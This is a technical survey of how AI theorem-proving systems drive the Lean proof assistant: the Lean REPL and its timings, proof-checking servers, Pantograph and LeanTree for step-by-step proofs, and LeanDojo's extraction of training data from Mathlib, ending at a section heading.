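# Programming interfaces to Lean for AI developers: the Lean REPL, Pantograph, LeanDojo and the Lean FRO's agent tools

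## Running Lean from another program: the Lean REPL and its speed

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant. People write mathematical statements and proofs in it as code, and Lean checks whether each proof is correct. Its developer is the Lean FRO (Lean Focused Research Organization), a non-profit that Leonardo de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded in July 2023. Most AI work on Lean imports Mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics that Lean's user community maintains.

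AI developers use Lean because it automatically checks machine-written proofs, and training a model may require millions of these checks. People normally use Lean in an editor, but an AI system has to run it from another program. The interfaces for this differ in how much of a proof they expose and how quickly they respond.

### What Lean does with a proof

The following theorem says that two natural numbers give the same sum in either order.

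```lean
theorem my_add_comm (x y : Nat) : x + y = y + x := by
  exact Nat.add_comm x y
```

The first line is the statement. The word `by` tells Lean that tactics follow, a tactic being a command that advances a proof. At this point Lean has one goal, which is a statement that still needs a proof, together with the hypotheses available for it:

```
x y : Nat
⊢ x + y = y + x
```

The proof state is the list of open goals. The tactic `exact` closes the goal by supplying a finished proof, here the existing theorem `Nat.add_comm`, and leaves the list empty. Someone without a proof can write `sorry` instead, and Lean accepts the theorem with a warning. According to Mathlib's manual, the command `#print axioms` reveals the missing proof by listing an axiom named `sorryAx`. AI systems often use `sorry`, for example to check that a statement is well formed before trying to prove it.

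According to Lean's reference manual, Lean processes such a file one top-level command at a time. It parses the text and then elaborates it, turning the short notation people write into fully explicit expressions and running any tactics. The kernel, a small type checker, then makes the final check. If the kernel accepts the theorem, Lean adds it to the environment, the collection of definitions and theorems loaded so far, and the next command starts from that larger environment. During elaboration, Lean also records the proof state at each point in the text in a side table called the info trees. Editors and many AI tools read goals from this table. Lean's documentation describes tactics as producing explicit proof terms for the kernel to check, so the tactics themselves need no special trust.

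### Four ways to run Lean

On 12 October 2024, Mert Ünsal asked on the Lean community's chat forum for the best way to get error messages and goals out of Lean from a program (Ünsal 2024, *Interacting with Lean 4*). Jason Rute, a researcher in machine learning for theorem proving, replied that there was no single answer and listed four approaches.

The simplest way to run Lean from another program is to write a file and run Lean on it from the command line. Lean checks the whole file and returns errors, warnings and any goals left open by unfinished proofs. Rute thought this was probably the slowest and most limited option. Every run starts a new process, which loads all the imports again. A program can reduce this repeated loading by checking several proofs in one run. *VERITAS* (2026) describes a proof-search system that puts all the candidate proofs for one step into a single file as separately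 named theorems, runs Lean once, and uses the positions in Lean's messages to match each error to its candidate. Lean then imports Mathlib once for the whole group, though it still has to elaborate every candidate.

A developer can instead write a tactic or command inside Lean, which is called metaprogramming. Lean Copilot and LLMLean work this way, calling a language model in the middle of a proof. The tactic has direct access to the current goal and every theorem in the environment, and there is no start-up delay because Lean is already running. However, it has no access to the text of the file. Rute pointed out that a tactic cannot read the other tactic proofs in a file, or even the proof it belongs to, so it cannot learn from how the author proved the previous lemma. Metaprogramming also takes expertise. Rute usually advised machine-learning researchers to find a partner who had it, but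 admitted that this was becoming unrealistic as the field sped up.

The language server, the process that editors query for errors, goals and definitions, gives access to both the text and the goals. Rute warned that it was hard to use and had imposed a fixed delay of 100 milliseconds in Lean 3. Ullrich answered that Lean 4 should have no such delay, but saw no reason to choose the server for machine learning over specialised interfaces such as Pantograph; it made more sense for an editor plugin. Oliver Dressler, who was writing a Python wrapper for the server, then posted timings in Ünsal's thread. Mathlib files opened one after another took roughly five to eight seconds each, but once a file was open, the server handled about 180 goal requests per second. The server therefore suits a program that sends many requests about a few files, such as one that collects data from existing proofs,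 much better than one that keeps opening new files.

The remaining approach is possible because much of Lean is written in Lean. An outside program can import Lean's parser, kernel and interpreter and combine them in its own way. This gives the program access to everything Lean has access to, but it takes the most development work. Rute had in mind something as drastic as a private fork of Lean, though he did not know whether anyone had built one, and he conceded that this approach was hard to separate from ordinary metaprogramming. The tool that many AI projects use falls somewhere between the two.

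### The Lean REPL

A REPL, or read-eval-print loop, is a program that reads a command, runs it, prints the result and waits for the next one. Kim Morrison (2023), in *REPL for Lean 4*, announced one for Lean in April 2023 and described it as primitive. The calling program starts the REPL as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. A session might begin by loading Mathlib:

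```json
{"cmd": "import Mathlib"}
```

The REPL replies with a number for the resulting environment:

```json
{"env": 0}
```

Environment 0 now stands for Lean with all of Mathlib loaded. Suppose that a model proposes to prove the theorem above with `rfl`, a tactic that closes an equation when Lean can reduce both sides to the same expression. The program sends the attempt and says which environment to run it in:

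```json
{"cmd": "theorem my_add_comm (x y : Nat) : x + y = y + x := by rfl", "env": 0}
```

The attempt fails, because `x` and `y` are variables and Lean cannot compute the sums. The reply (with the error text shortened) gives the position of the failing tactic:

```json
{"messages":
 [{"severity": "error",
   "pos": {"line": 1, "column": 54},
   "endPos": {"line": 1, "column": 57},
   "data": "tactic 'rfl' failed ..."}],
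 "env": 1}
```

The program can ignore environment 1 and go back to environment 0 with a better proof:

```json
{"cmd": "theorem my_add_comm (x y : Nat) : x + y = y + x := by exact Nat.add_comm x y", "env": 0}
```

This time the reply is `{"env": 2}` with no errors, and a later command can build on the theorem by naming that environment:

```json
{"cmd": "example : 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 := my_add_comm 2 3", "env": 2}
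```

A program can therefore backtrack without an undo command by starting from any earlier environment number. For example, it can try fifty different proofs from environment 0 without loading Mathlib a second time. According to the REPL's documentation, a command may contain imports only if it names no environment, in which case the REPL creates a new one. When a command contains `sorry`, the reply also lists the goal at that point and a number for the proof state, from which the program can continue one tactic at a time in the REPL's tactic mode.

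File mode uses the same mechanism, but the program sends a path instead of the code, as in `{"path": "test/file.lean", "allTactics": true}`, and the REPL runs the whole file. With `allTactics` set to true, the reply lists every tactic in the file with its position and the goals it was applied to. For a file whose last line proves `f + g = 39` by `exact rfl`, the list has one entry, with the tactic `exact rfl` and the goal `⊢ f + g = 39`.

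A session ends when its process does, so the REPL can also save, or "pickle", an environment to disk. The command `{"pickleTo": "path/to/file.olean", "env": 7}` writes environment 7 to a file, and `unpickleEnvFrom` restores it under a new number. This also works on another machine if the same imports are available there. The file is small because it holds only what the session added to its imports. Notation that a session defines for a limited scope is not restored, and the documentation lists fixing this as future work.

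The REPL must use exactly the same Lean version (toolchain) as the project it loads. In May 2023, the REPL crashed when an early user, Fabian Glöckle, imported a Mathlib file, because the REPL was on a Lean version from March and Mathlib had moved to one from April. Python programs can use the REPL through LeanInteract, a wrapper that Auguste Poiroux announced in April 2025.

### Why speed depends on loading Mathlib once

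Ullrich (2026), in *A deep dive into Lean's processing pipeline*, reports that building Mathlib's more than 9,000 files from source took nine and a half minutes on a server processor, with about 23 cores' worth of work running at once. Users do not have to repeat this build for each proof, because Lean stores the compiled result for each file in an `.olean` file, which it can map straight into memory. A new Lean process still has to load those files, merge their environments and run any initialisation code they contain before it reaches the first line of the proof, and for a short proof this takes longer than checking the proof itself.

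Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *LeanFlow*. LeanFlow is an agent system that turns mathematical papers into Lean projects, and its checker, LeanProbe, is a layer on top of LeanInteract. LeanProbe processes everything before a theorem, stores the environment at that point, and tries candidate proofs against it one after another. The group timed twenty short theorems from analysis, algebra, set theory and number theory. On a Mac, a check against the stored environment averaged 8 to 48 milliseconds, depending on the subject, while the same check with a freshly started server took about 4 seconds. On Linux, the check took 9 to 46 milliseconds with the stored environment and about 2.4 seconds with a fresh server.

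Preparing the environment takes time, so the saving depends on how many candidates a program tries. If preparation takes *P* seconds, a cached check *c* and a full run from the command line *f*, then *n* candidates take *P + nc* seconds with the cache and *nf* without it. For the analysis theorems on the Mac, *P* was 6.0 seconds, *c* was 0.04 and *f* was 3.9. A single candidate is quicker without the cache, but two take 6.1 seconds with it and 7.8 without, and ten take 6.4 and 39. In a second benchmark, LeanProbe worked through files of five theorems, checking each once with `sorry` and once with its full proof, and was 9 to 14 times as fast as rerunning Lean on the growing file. Each timing comes from a single run, and these are quick proofs. The cache saves only the same few seconds on a proof that takes a minute to elaborate.

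A warm session like this serves one agent working on one file. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates thousands of proofs and learns from which ones pass, needs many sessions at once. *Kimina Lean Server* (Dos Santos, de Saxcé and colleagues, 2025) describes a server that runs a pool of REPL processes for this purpose. The public announcement (Dos Santos, 2025) says the team had used the server to train its own model, Kimina-Prover. The server splits each incoming script into a header, which contains the imports, and a body. It looks for an idle process that has already loaded the same header and sends it only the body. If none exists, it starts one. When the cache runs out of space, the server discards the least recently used header.

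In the team's test of 100 proofs on a laptop, caching cut the total time from 8 minutes 14 seconds to 5 minutes 50 seconds, or by about 30 per cent. This reduction is modest compared with LeanProbe's figures because much of the time was spent on the proofs themselves. Adding processors increased speed more. On 1,000 proofs, the server's throughput rose from 0.83 proofs per second with 8 CPUs to 1.67 with 16, 2.82 with 32 and 4.33 with 60.

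With warm processes, each request has to go to a machine that holds the right state. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a prover from the company Harmonic that avoids this by including in each request all the information needed to reconstruct the proof state. Any REPL process on any machine can then take the next request, so the operators can add or remove machines as demand changes. When the search finds a proof, the system writes it to a complete file and runs the file through Lean again to catch kernel errors and list the axioms used.

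Memory also limits how many Lean processes fit on a machine. Ullrich reports that Lean's new module system, which lets Lean skip the private parts of imported files, cut the memory that `import Mathlib` needs by 48 per cent.

### A test of three set-ups

AXLE is a hosted service from the company Axiom Math that lets programs use Lean without installing it. A program sends code over the internet, specifies the Lean and Mathlib versions, and gets a structured answer. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 tools, including plain compilation, a stricter check that a proof establishes the intended statement, and tools that split, merge and repair proofs. The service is free and had handled over 500 million requests by June 2026. It keeps Mathlib loaded, as Kimina Lean Server does, but runs each request in its own sandboxed process, so a crash or stray definition in one proof cannot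 affect the next. The tradeoff is that it keeps no session, so a program cannot hold a proof open and step through it. The public service also accepts only a fixed set of imports.

The same paper compares AXLE with Kimina Lean Server and with starting Lean afresh for every proof. The company's researchers drew 5,000 proofs at random from a public set of competition-style problems and reduced the imports of each to `import Mathlib`. They ran all three set-ups on the same type of cloud machine with 8 virtual CPUs, checking eight proofs at a time with a limit of 150 seconds per proof. Every proof got the same verdict in all three set-ups, with 4,708 passing, 287 failing and 5 running out of time.

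| Set-up | Median time | 90th percentile | Proofs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina Lean Server | 0.75 s | 6.38 s | 2.13 |
| AXLE | 1.05 s | 5.96 s | 2.09 |
| Lean started afresh | 5.14 s | 9.81 s | 1.03 |

The median time when starting afresh is about seven times Kimina's, but starting afresh still completes half as many proofs per second. Slow proofs explain the difference between these ratios. With eight proofs always in progress, 1.03 proofs per second means an average of 7.8 seconds per proof, compared with 3.8 for Kimina. Loading Mathlib therefore takes about four seconds each time, and the rest is elaboration, which all three set-ups must do.

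AXLE's makers ran this test themselves. They switched off some of AXLE's record-keeping to match the work Kimina does, left Kimina on its default settings, and excluded network and queueing time, which users of the hosted service would notice. AXLE was still slightly slower, so they don't appear to have chosen the conditions to favor it.

### When Lean is the bottleneck

The REPL's speed matters little if the language model is slower than Lean. Rute remarked in October 2024 that the model is often the bottleneck, and added in January 2025 that running a benchmark from the command line is good enough if generating a proof takes far longer than compiling it. Ünsal had the opposite experience with a 7-billion-parameter model, which could produce a short proof step in about 10 milliseconds, while the REPL took around half a second to check a single statement. For such cases, Rute suggested putting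 500, 1,000 or 2,000 statements in one file and timing a single run to see how fast Lean could go without the overhead.

Agents that use large models are mostly in Rute's situation. Milikić and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on five computer-science proving projects, once with LeanProbe and once with only terminal commands, both times without LeanFlow's task queue. The model finished all five projects both ways. It made fewer calls with LeanProbe on four of them, for instance 20 instead of 29 on a proof of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. Each setup was run once per project, and LeanProbe's feedback is more detailed as well as faster, so speed may have had little to do with the reduction.

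Lean is a bottleneck in reinforcement learning. Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, trained a prover with 8 billion parameters on batches of 1,024 candidate proofs. Checking a batch took 64 Lean workers about 420 of the 1,050 seconds in a training step, even with environments already loaded and a limit of 60 seconds per proof. Their worker pool was reasonably efficient, since Kimina Lean Server was only about 8 per cent faster on a separate set of 10,000 proofs.

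Milikic and colleagues gained little from adding workers beyond 32. Going from 32 to 64 raised throughput by 15 per cent, and going to 96 added less than 1 per cent. They attribute this to the slowest checks, which decide when a batch ends, but a shortage of processor cores could explain it just as well. The 64-worker pool already used the largest CPU allocation readily available to the group. AXLE showed a similar plateau when requests outnumbered cores. On 8 virtual CPUs, its throughput rose about sevenfold between one request at a time and eight, then stayed flat at sixteen while the median wait went from 1.05 to 4.68 seconds. Kimina's throughput, by contrast, was still rising between 32 and 60 CPUs. The plateau at 64 workers therefore probably reflects the limits of one university cluster rather than a limit of Lean. Kimina-Prover's developers report using 640 cores for checking, and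 Milikic and colleagues accept that the problem may be smaller for groups working on that scale.

Their own solution was to predict some of the verdicts. While Lean is still checking the proofs, a pair of neural networks on the GPUs predicts whether it would accept each one. When the predictions are ready, after about 90 seconds, the system keeps the verdicts that Lean has already returned, about 43 per cent of the total, and uses predictions for the rest. This cut the training step to 720 seconds. The resulting prover solved 62.2 per cent of the problems in miniF2F, a set of competition problems, at the first attempt, against 62.4 per cent with Lean alone. Cutting Lean's time limit to 13 seconds instead saved as much time but gave a weaker prover, which solved 59.8 per cent. A short limit rejects valid proofs. When the group rechecked proofs that had timed out at 60 seconds and gave them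 ten minutes, 58 per cent of those that finished were valid. The share of invalid proofs that the networks wrongly accepted rose from 18 to 29 per cent during training, so Lean still had to check the final proofs.

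## Working inside an unfinished proof: tactic mode, Pantograph and LeanTree

The set-ups compared so far check a proof only after the model has written all of it, an approach called whole-proof generation. In step-by-step generation, as *LeanDojo-v2* (2026) describes it, the model proposes one tactic, Lean runs it, and the model receives the resulting goals before proposing the next. If a tactic fails, the goals don't change and the model can try another.

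A model that writes a whole proof at once has to predict how each tactic will change the goals. Kripner, Šustr and Straka (2025) argue in *LeanTree* that this requires a more powerful model, which developers may have to retrain when Lean changes. When a model generates a proof step by step, Lean computes each tactic's effect, but the interface must be able to stop mid-proof, report the proof state and continue from it later.

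### The REPL's tactic mode

The REPL does this in tactic mode, which Lean's documentation still labels experimental. A program enters it by sending a statement with `sorry` in place of the proof:

```json
{"cmd": "example : ∀ n : Nat, n + 0 = n := by sorry"}
```

The reply gives the new proof state the number 0. The program then sends a tactic and says which state to apply it to:

```json
{"tactic": "intro n", "proofState": 0}
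```

The tactic `intro n` gives a name to an arbitrary number, and the REPL returns a new state with the goal that remains:

```json
{"proofState": 1, "goals": ["n : Nat\n⊢ n + 0 = n"]}
```

Sending `rfl` to state 1 produces a state with an empty list of goals. Earlier states remain available, as earlier environments do in command mode, so a search can try ten tactics from state 1 and continue from the states produced by those that succeed. The REPL can also save a proof state to disk.

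According to the documentation, a program can do nothing further with a completed proof state. No command replaces the original `sorry` with the finished tactics and returns the new environment. To use the theorem later, the program has to assemble the proof text and submit it in command mode.

### Proofs that never reached the kernel

Until April 2025, the Lean REPL's tactic mode could show no remaining goals even when a proof was incorrect. On 9 April, Matěj Kripner posted several "proofs" of 1 = 0 that tactic mode had accepted. Morrison (2025), in *request for help on the REPL*, replied that the REPL never sent proofs built in tactic mode to the kernel. The kernel accepts only complete proofs, and a proof in progress contains metavariables, the holes that later steps must fill, but the REPL did not call the kernel even after the last goal was closed.

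One of the bad proofs established 1 = 0 by citing the theorem itself. Auguste Poiroux, the developer of LeanInteract, traced this kind of error to the REPL running the tactic in an environment that already contained the unproved theorem. Other bad proofs left a hole that did not appear in the list of goals. Kripner and colleagues found 12 incorrect proofs of this sort when they ran their prover on the validation half of miniF2F. One ended with `simpa using h _`, where the underscore stands for an argument that Lean has to work out. Tactic mode reported success even though Lean could not work it out, and checking the same proof as a complete theorem produced the error "don't know how to synthesize placeholder".

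Morrison merged Poiroux's fix on 10 April. After each tactic, the REPL now checks the whole proof built so far and adds a `proofStatus` field to its reply. The first version rejected many valid proofs, and a correction followed a day later, but the REPL still could not recognise correct proofs that branch. Kripner gave a small example, in which a program sets out to prove 1 = 1 and begins with this step:

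```json
{"tactic": "have : 2 = 2 := by sorry", "proofState": 0}
```

The tactic `have` introduces an intermediate fact. Here it creates two proof states, one for the side fact 2 = 2 and one for the main goal, and the REPL treats them as separate copies of the proof. The program closes each goal with `rfl`, but neither copy becomes a complete proof. In the first, the main goal stays open permanently, so the REPL returns "Incomplete: contains metavariable(s)". In the second, the `sorry` stays in place, so the REPL returns "Incomplete: contains sorry". A program can avoid this by proving the side fact first and then sending the `have` again with the finished proof inside it.

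Poiroux defended the strict check, arguing that wrongly rejecting a proof is better than wrongly accepting one. Another user, RexWang, objected that a program can always recheck a finished proof in command mode, but a wrong rejection may stop a search from exploring a correct path. RexWang's argument seems stronger for a search that does recheck its results.

LeanTree, a Python interface built on top of the REPL, checks only the newly filled holes. If a partial proof has holes of types *G*₁, …, *G*ₙ and a tactic fills them with terms *g*₁, …, *g*ₙ, LeanTree uses the kernel to check that each *g*ᵢ has type *G*ᵢ. If every step passes, the whole proof is correct, and open branches elsewhere don't affect the check. This also saves work. If each of 20 tactics adds a piece of equal size, rechecking the whole proof every time means checking 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 pieces, while LeanTree checks 20.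 It is hard to distinguish holes that are still open goals from holes that nothing will ever fill, and Poiroux worried that mistakes there would let bad proofs through again. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) still describes the REPL as checking the whole proof after each tactic, although that passage largely repeats the 2025 paper.

Provers that use these interfaces therefore don't rely on them to decide whether a finished proof is correct. Kripner and colleagues run every proof they find through Lean directly, without the REPL or their own check. Harmonic likewise re-runs its system's finished proofs as complete files. According to *Aristotle*, the company's REPL, which is derived from the community's, can also check the terms that tactics produce along the way, which catches many errors before the search builds on them.

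A program that checks a complete file only for error messages can still accept an unfinished proof. The tactic `apply?`, which searches the library for applicable theorems, has the same effect as `sorry` if left in a proof. Kripner and colleagues found it in two published proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and LeanTree bans it by default.

### Goals that depend on each other

A single tactic often replaces one goal with several. For example, to prove that *nm* = 0 exactly when *n* or *m* is 0, a prover can split each number into the cases "zero" and "not zero", which produces four goals. Lean keeps these goals in a list, and a tactic usually acts on the first one, so a program that treats the list as one unit cannot reach the fourth goal until it has closed the other three. If the program separates the goals, it can work on them in any order or in parallel, and reuse a proof when the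 same goal appears elsewhere.

The search then forms an AND-OR tree. A goal needs only one successful tactic (OR), but a tactic succeeds only if the prover closes every goal that tactic produces (AND). Since one unprovable goal makes the whole tactic fail, Aristotle works on the hardest goal first. So does Reap, a prover that Wang, Ren and colleagues built at Peking University and IQuest Research (*REAP*, 2026).

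Some goals cannot be separated, because they share a metavariable. Researchers call this metavariable coupling. *Pantograph* (2024), a paper on the Stanford interface of that name, illustrates it with a proof of 2 ≤ 5 by transitivity, the rule that *a* ≤ *b* and *b* ≤ *c* together give *a* ≤ *c*. Lean can apply the rule before anyone has chosen the middle number, which it leaves as a hole, `?z`:

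```
?1 : 2 ≤ ?z
?2 : ?z ≤ 5
?z : ℕ
```

If two machines work on the first two goals separately, one might set `?z` to 7 and prove 2 ≤ 7, while the other sets it to 0 and proves 0 ≤ 5. Each closes its goal, but the two proofs can't be combined because `?z` must have a single value. Once the search sets `?z` to 3 everywhere, the goals become 2 ≤ 3 and 3 ≤ 5, and it can prove them independently.

Aristotle and Reap separate the goals that a tactic produces only if none of them contains a metavariable. Otherwise, they keep all the goals together. LeanTree keeps together only the goals that share a metavariable, so it can split some groups that Aristotle and Reap would not.

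### Pantograph

Leni Aniva and colleagues designed Pantograph as an alternative to the language server, which makes a program track cursor positions in a text it doesn't otherwise need. They wrote it entirely in Lean, and programs can use it from Python, through its REPL or as a C library.

When a proof state has several goals, the program chooses which one to work on. In Pantograph's automatic mode, the default, the other goals stay in the list, so a tactic that turns `?1` into `?3` changes `[?1, ?2]` to `[?3, ?2]`. With automatic mode off, the new state contains only `?3`, and `?2` becomes dormant, meaning unsolved but absent from the current state. The command `goal.continue` brings it back. In the example above, the program can apply `exact 3` to `?z` and receive a state with no goals, but the proof is unfinished because 2 ≤ 3 and 3 ≤ 5 are dormant. The program then calls `goal.continue`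 to bring them back and closes each with `decide`, a tactic that settles a statement by computation.

Pantograph reports which goals are coupled and lets the program decide how to handle them. One option is to do what Aesop does, a search tactic that uses no machine learning. When Aesop solves a goal, it adds all the goals coupled to that goal back to the search.

Pantograph can also run part of a long tactic, such as `calc`, which proves an equation through a chain of intermediate steps, or `conv`, which rewrites a chosen part of an expression. A person in an editor sees the effect of each line, but LeanDojo, an earlier Python interface, could run these tactics only as a whole. With Pantograph, a program trying to prove `a + b = b + c` can send the first line of a `calc` block, `a + b = a + a`, and receive the goal that would remain, `a + a = b + c`. That goal is false in general, so the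 program can abandon this approach before writing the rest of the block.

A model can also begin with an outline, stating the main steps and leaving their proofs for later:

```lean
example (x y z : Nat) : x + y + z = z + y + x := by
  have swap : x + y = y + x := sorry
  sorry
```

Pantograph turns each `sorry` into a goal. The first is `x + y = y + x`, and the second is the original statement with `swap` added as a hypothesis. In April 2025, Poiroux used this method in a draft change to the REPL that keeps all the goals of a theorem in one proof state. With this change, the REPL reported Kripner's branching example as completed. Pantograph can also add a finished proof to the environment as a lemma for later proofs, but not while another proof is open.

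The paper lists several limits. If a faulty tactic discards a metavariable, Pantograph cannot detect the error until the end of the proof. If two machines finish two branches of the same proof, Pantograph cannot join the results. Supporting each major Lean version also takes a lot of work, because Pantograph depends closely on Lean's internals. Kripner and colleagues add that Pantograph treats theorems as independent units, which makes it awkward for building a file in which each definition or theorem uses earlier ones.

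### Two early experiments

Aniva and colleagues tested the outlining feature with a method called draft, sketch, prove. For each miniF2F problem, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a proof in ordinary language and turned it into one or three Lean outlines. Pantograph extracted the goals, and the system tried to close them with three standard automation tactics (`aesop`, `simp` and `linarith`). It solved 14.7 per cent of the test problems with one outline and 28.4 per cent with three. The average time per problem rose only from 28 to 36 seconds, because the language model accounted for most of the running time. Nobody had trained the model for the task. The test shows that the method works in Lean, but it doesn't measure how much the outlines helped, because it had no comparison without them.

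LeanTree (Kripner et al.) tested step-by-step access more directly, using one model, Llemma-7B, in three ways on the miniF2F test set. The model solved 18.4 per cent of the problems when it wrote one tactic at a time and was given the current goals, 5.3 per cent when it did so without the goals, and 9.6 per cent when it wrote whole proofs. Writing in small steps therefore lowered the model's score, but providing the goals raised it by more. Llemma-7B is a small model from 2023, however, and a stronger model may predict the goals well enough to need less help.

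### Whether step-by-step access still pays

Li, Shui and colleagues (2026) report in *MAESTRO* that whole-proof generation has become the more popular approach, partly because it suits reinforcement learning and parallel sampling. But long proofs are rarely correct at the first attempt, so recent systems revise them using Lean's feedback. Their system, Maestro, is a team of agents working on a shared set of Lean files. A coordinating agent states the lemmas that the proof seems to need and marks the unproved ones with `sorry`. Other agents try to prove them in parallel and report why an attempt failed. The coordinator can then retry a lemma, correct its statement or abandon a whole branch of the plan. After every change, Lean must still be able to process the files, which may contain `sorry`.

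The agents reach Lean through shell commands and a Lean server that uses MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools. They also have a local copy of Loogle, a search engine for Mathlib. The work is divided into lemmas with complete statements. This avoids the coupling problem because the statements have no holes, so two agents can prove two lemmas without choosing conflicting values. Aristotle similarly allows no metavariables in goals that come from an explicit `sorry`.

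With Claude Opus 5, Maestro proved 34 of 48 theorems from recent research papers, while the same model in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, proved 19. On PutnamBench, a set of 672 university competition problems, the scores were nearly equal, at 669 and 667. Splitting proofs into lemmas does not explain the improvement. On FATE-X, a set of 100 hard algebra problems, Claude Fable 5 solved 77 alone, 76 with a simple scheme that kept dividing failed lemmas, and 91 in Maestro. Li and colleagues credit Maestro's coordinator, which in one case discarded 22 lemmas, 19 of them already proved, because they rested on a bad early choice. These comparisons test ways of organising agents, and none gives the same agents a tactic-by-tactic interface, so they don't show whether one would help.

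Other systems from 2026 use a range of interfaces. *VERITAS* describes a search that submits whole candidate proofs, keeps the parts Lean accepts, reads the remaining goal from Lean's output and requests several ways to finish the proof from there. This gives the search much of the benefit of proof states without tactic mode. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a search over whole proofs in which one model proposes repairs and another decides whether to accept them. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) uses a conventional search that tries up to 32 tactics at each proof state.

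| Paper | What the model submits | How it reaches Lean |
|---|---|---|
| *Aristotle* | one or more tactics | its own version of the REPL |
| Kripner and Straka | one tactic | LeanTree, on top of the REPL |
| *LeanDojo-v2* | one tactic | Pantograph |
| *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* | one tactic | LeanDojo |
| Wang and colleagues | one tactic, often a long one | a search that runs inside Lean |
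| *VERITAS* | the rest of a proof | complete files |
| Li and colleagues | lemmas and whole files | shell commands and an MCP server |

The best recent evidence for step-by-step search comes from small models. Reap runs its search as a Lean tactic and calls outside the process only for the model's predictions. Using a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it solved 79.9 per cent of the miniF2F test set with 32 attempts per problem. Kimina-Prover-RL, a whole-proof model of the same size, reached 76.6 per cent with 32 attempts. This comparison favours Reap, because Reap also uses a separate 8-billion-parameter model to find relevant theorems, and each of its attempts is a search of up to 8,192 simulations. Pythagoras-Prover, a whole-proof model with 4 billion parameters, reached 86.1 per cent.

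Kripner and Straka trained a model with 1 billion parameters from scratch, and it solved 50.8 per cent of the same problems with 16 attempts at each. They estimate that this took about a ninetieth of the computation of HyperTree Proof Search, an earlier system of the same kind that scored lower. Their program could also use proof states to discard at once any tactic that led back to a goal it was already trying to prove. In a typical run, these made up 18 per cent of the otherwise valid tactics.

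They concede that large language models now lead the field, but attribute part of that lead to convenience, since a general model can write proofs as text without any adaptation, while a step-by-step prover first needs special training data and search software. They consider it an open question which approach is better for the same amount of computation. Reap's training suggests that the two approaches may be converging. As its model improved, it used fewer steps and did more in each one, stating intermediate facts and calling several automation tactics.

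## Extracting training data from existing proofs: LeanDojo and later tools

A step-by-step prover learns from examples that pair a goal with the tactic a person used on it. Mathlib's source files contain only the tactics. For instance, a proof that "p or q" implies "q or p" might begin with `intro p`, and the file shows nothing else about that step. Lean computes the goals when it runs the tactic, and a person reads them in the editor. *Pantograph* gives this example of a record that includes them (layout tidied):

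```json
{"goalBefore": "⊢ ∀ (p q : Prop), p ∨ q → q ∨ p",
 "tactic": "intro p",
 "goalAfter": "p : Prop\n⊢ ∀ (q : Prop), p ∨ q → q ∨ p"}
```

Source files also leave out the full names of premises, the existing theorems and definitions that a step uses. Proofs contain short names such as `mod_self`, and Lean determines from context which theorem each one refers to. Training a model to choose premises requires the exact theorem and its statement, which is often in another file.

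### How LeanDojo traces a project

Yang, Swope and colleagues (2023), in *LeanDojo*, presented the first tool to locate the premises in Lean proofs. Their worked example, written in Lean 3, proves that the greatest common divisor of a number and itself is that number:

```lean
theorem gcd_self (n : nat) : gcd n n = n :=
begin
  cases n,
  { unfold gcd },
  unfold gcd,
  rewrite mod_self,
  apply gcd_zero_left
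end
```

The tactic `cases n` splits the proof into the case where *n* is 0, which follows from the definition of `gcd`, and the case where *n* is *k* + 1. In the second case, unfolding the definition changes the goal to gcd((*k* + 1) % (*k* + 1), *k* + 1) = *k* + 1, where % is the remainder after division. Rewriting with `mod_self`, the theorem that a number divided by itself leaves remainder 0, reduces the goal to gcd(0, *k* + 1) = *k* + 1, which follows from the theorem `gcd_zero_left`.

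LeanDojo starts by building a graph of which files import which, and a syntax tree for each file. It uses these to work out which premises a proof may use: those defined earlier in the same file and those in imported files. For example, the proof of `gcd_zero_left` cannot use `gcd_self`, because `gcd_self` is defined later. On average, this narrows the premises available to a theorem in Mathlib from 130,262 to 33,160.

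LeanDojo then lists every tactic with the proof state before and after it. Lean 3 could already export syntax trees and proof states, but it could not report which theorem a short name referred to. Yang and colleagues therefore patched Lean to record what goes into elaboration and what comes out. The input shows where the author wrote `mod_self`. The output gives the full name, `nat.mod_self`, and the place where the library defines it. In simplified form, the record for this step is:

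```json
{"tactic": "rewrite mod_self",
 "state_before": "⊢ gcd ((k + 1) % (k + 1)) (k + 1) = k + 1",
 "state_after": "⊢ gcd 0 (k + 1) = k + 1",
 "premises": [{"full_name": "nat.mod_self",
               "def_path": "data/nat/lemmas.lean"}]}
```

The patched Lean only extracts data. An unpatched copy of Lean checks the proofs that models write, so a mistake in the patch could corrupt the data but could not cause an incorrect proof to be accepted.

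The patch works only with Lean 3. According to an appendix to the paper, LeanDojo extracts the same information from Lean 4, but the appendix does not explain how. Lean 4 keeps the results of elaboration in its info trees, so a tool can read them without a patch. In LeanDojo's syntax trees for Lean 4, each identifier can include the file and position of its definition.

Short names also caused errors when programs ran proofs. An earlier tool for Lean 3, lean-gym, rejected 21.1 per cent of the correct human proofs that Yang and colleagues gave it. Lean groups related names into namespaces, and it can resolve a short name differently inside a namespace than in code that only opens the namespace. Because lean-gym only opened the namespace, a short name such as `read` could refer to the wrong definition. LeanDojo inserts its own code as a tactic exactly where the original proof was, so short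 names refer to the same definitions as before. LeanDojo rejected 1.4 per cent of the same proofs.

### The cost of tracing

LeanDojo's *Source code for lean_dojo.interaction.dojo* shows that a program needs a traced copy of the project before it can try a tactic on any theorem, because LeanDojo uses the data extracted by tracing to find where the original proof starts and ends.

Tracing a large project takes a lot of computation. The compiled files that make `import Mathlib` quick do not contain the goals between proof steps, so a tool has to elaborate every proof again to recover them. Ullrich's nine-and-a-half-minute build on a server is a rough minimum for tracing Mathlib, because tracing also has to write out the results.

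A new release of LeanDojo can make an old trace unusable. LeanDojo's current code checks the traced project for the helper file `Lean4Repl.lean`. If the file is missing, the program stops with an error message that describes the trace as outdated and refers to release 2.0.0. LeanDojo-v2 runs tactics through Pantograph instead.

### LeanDojo's benchmark and ReProver

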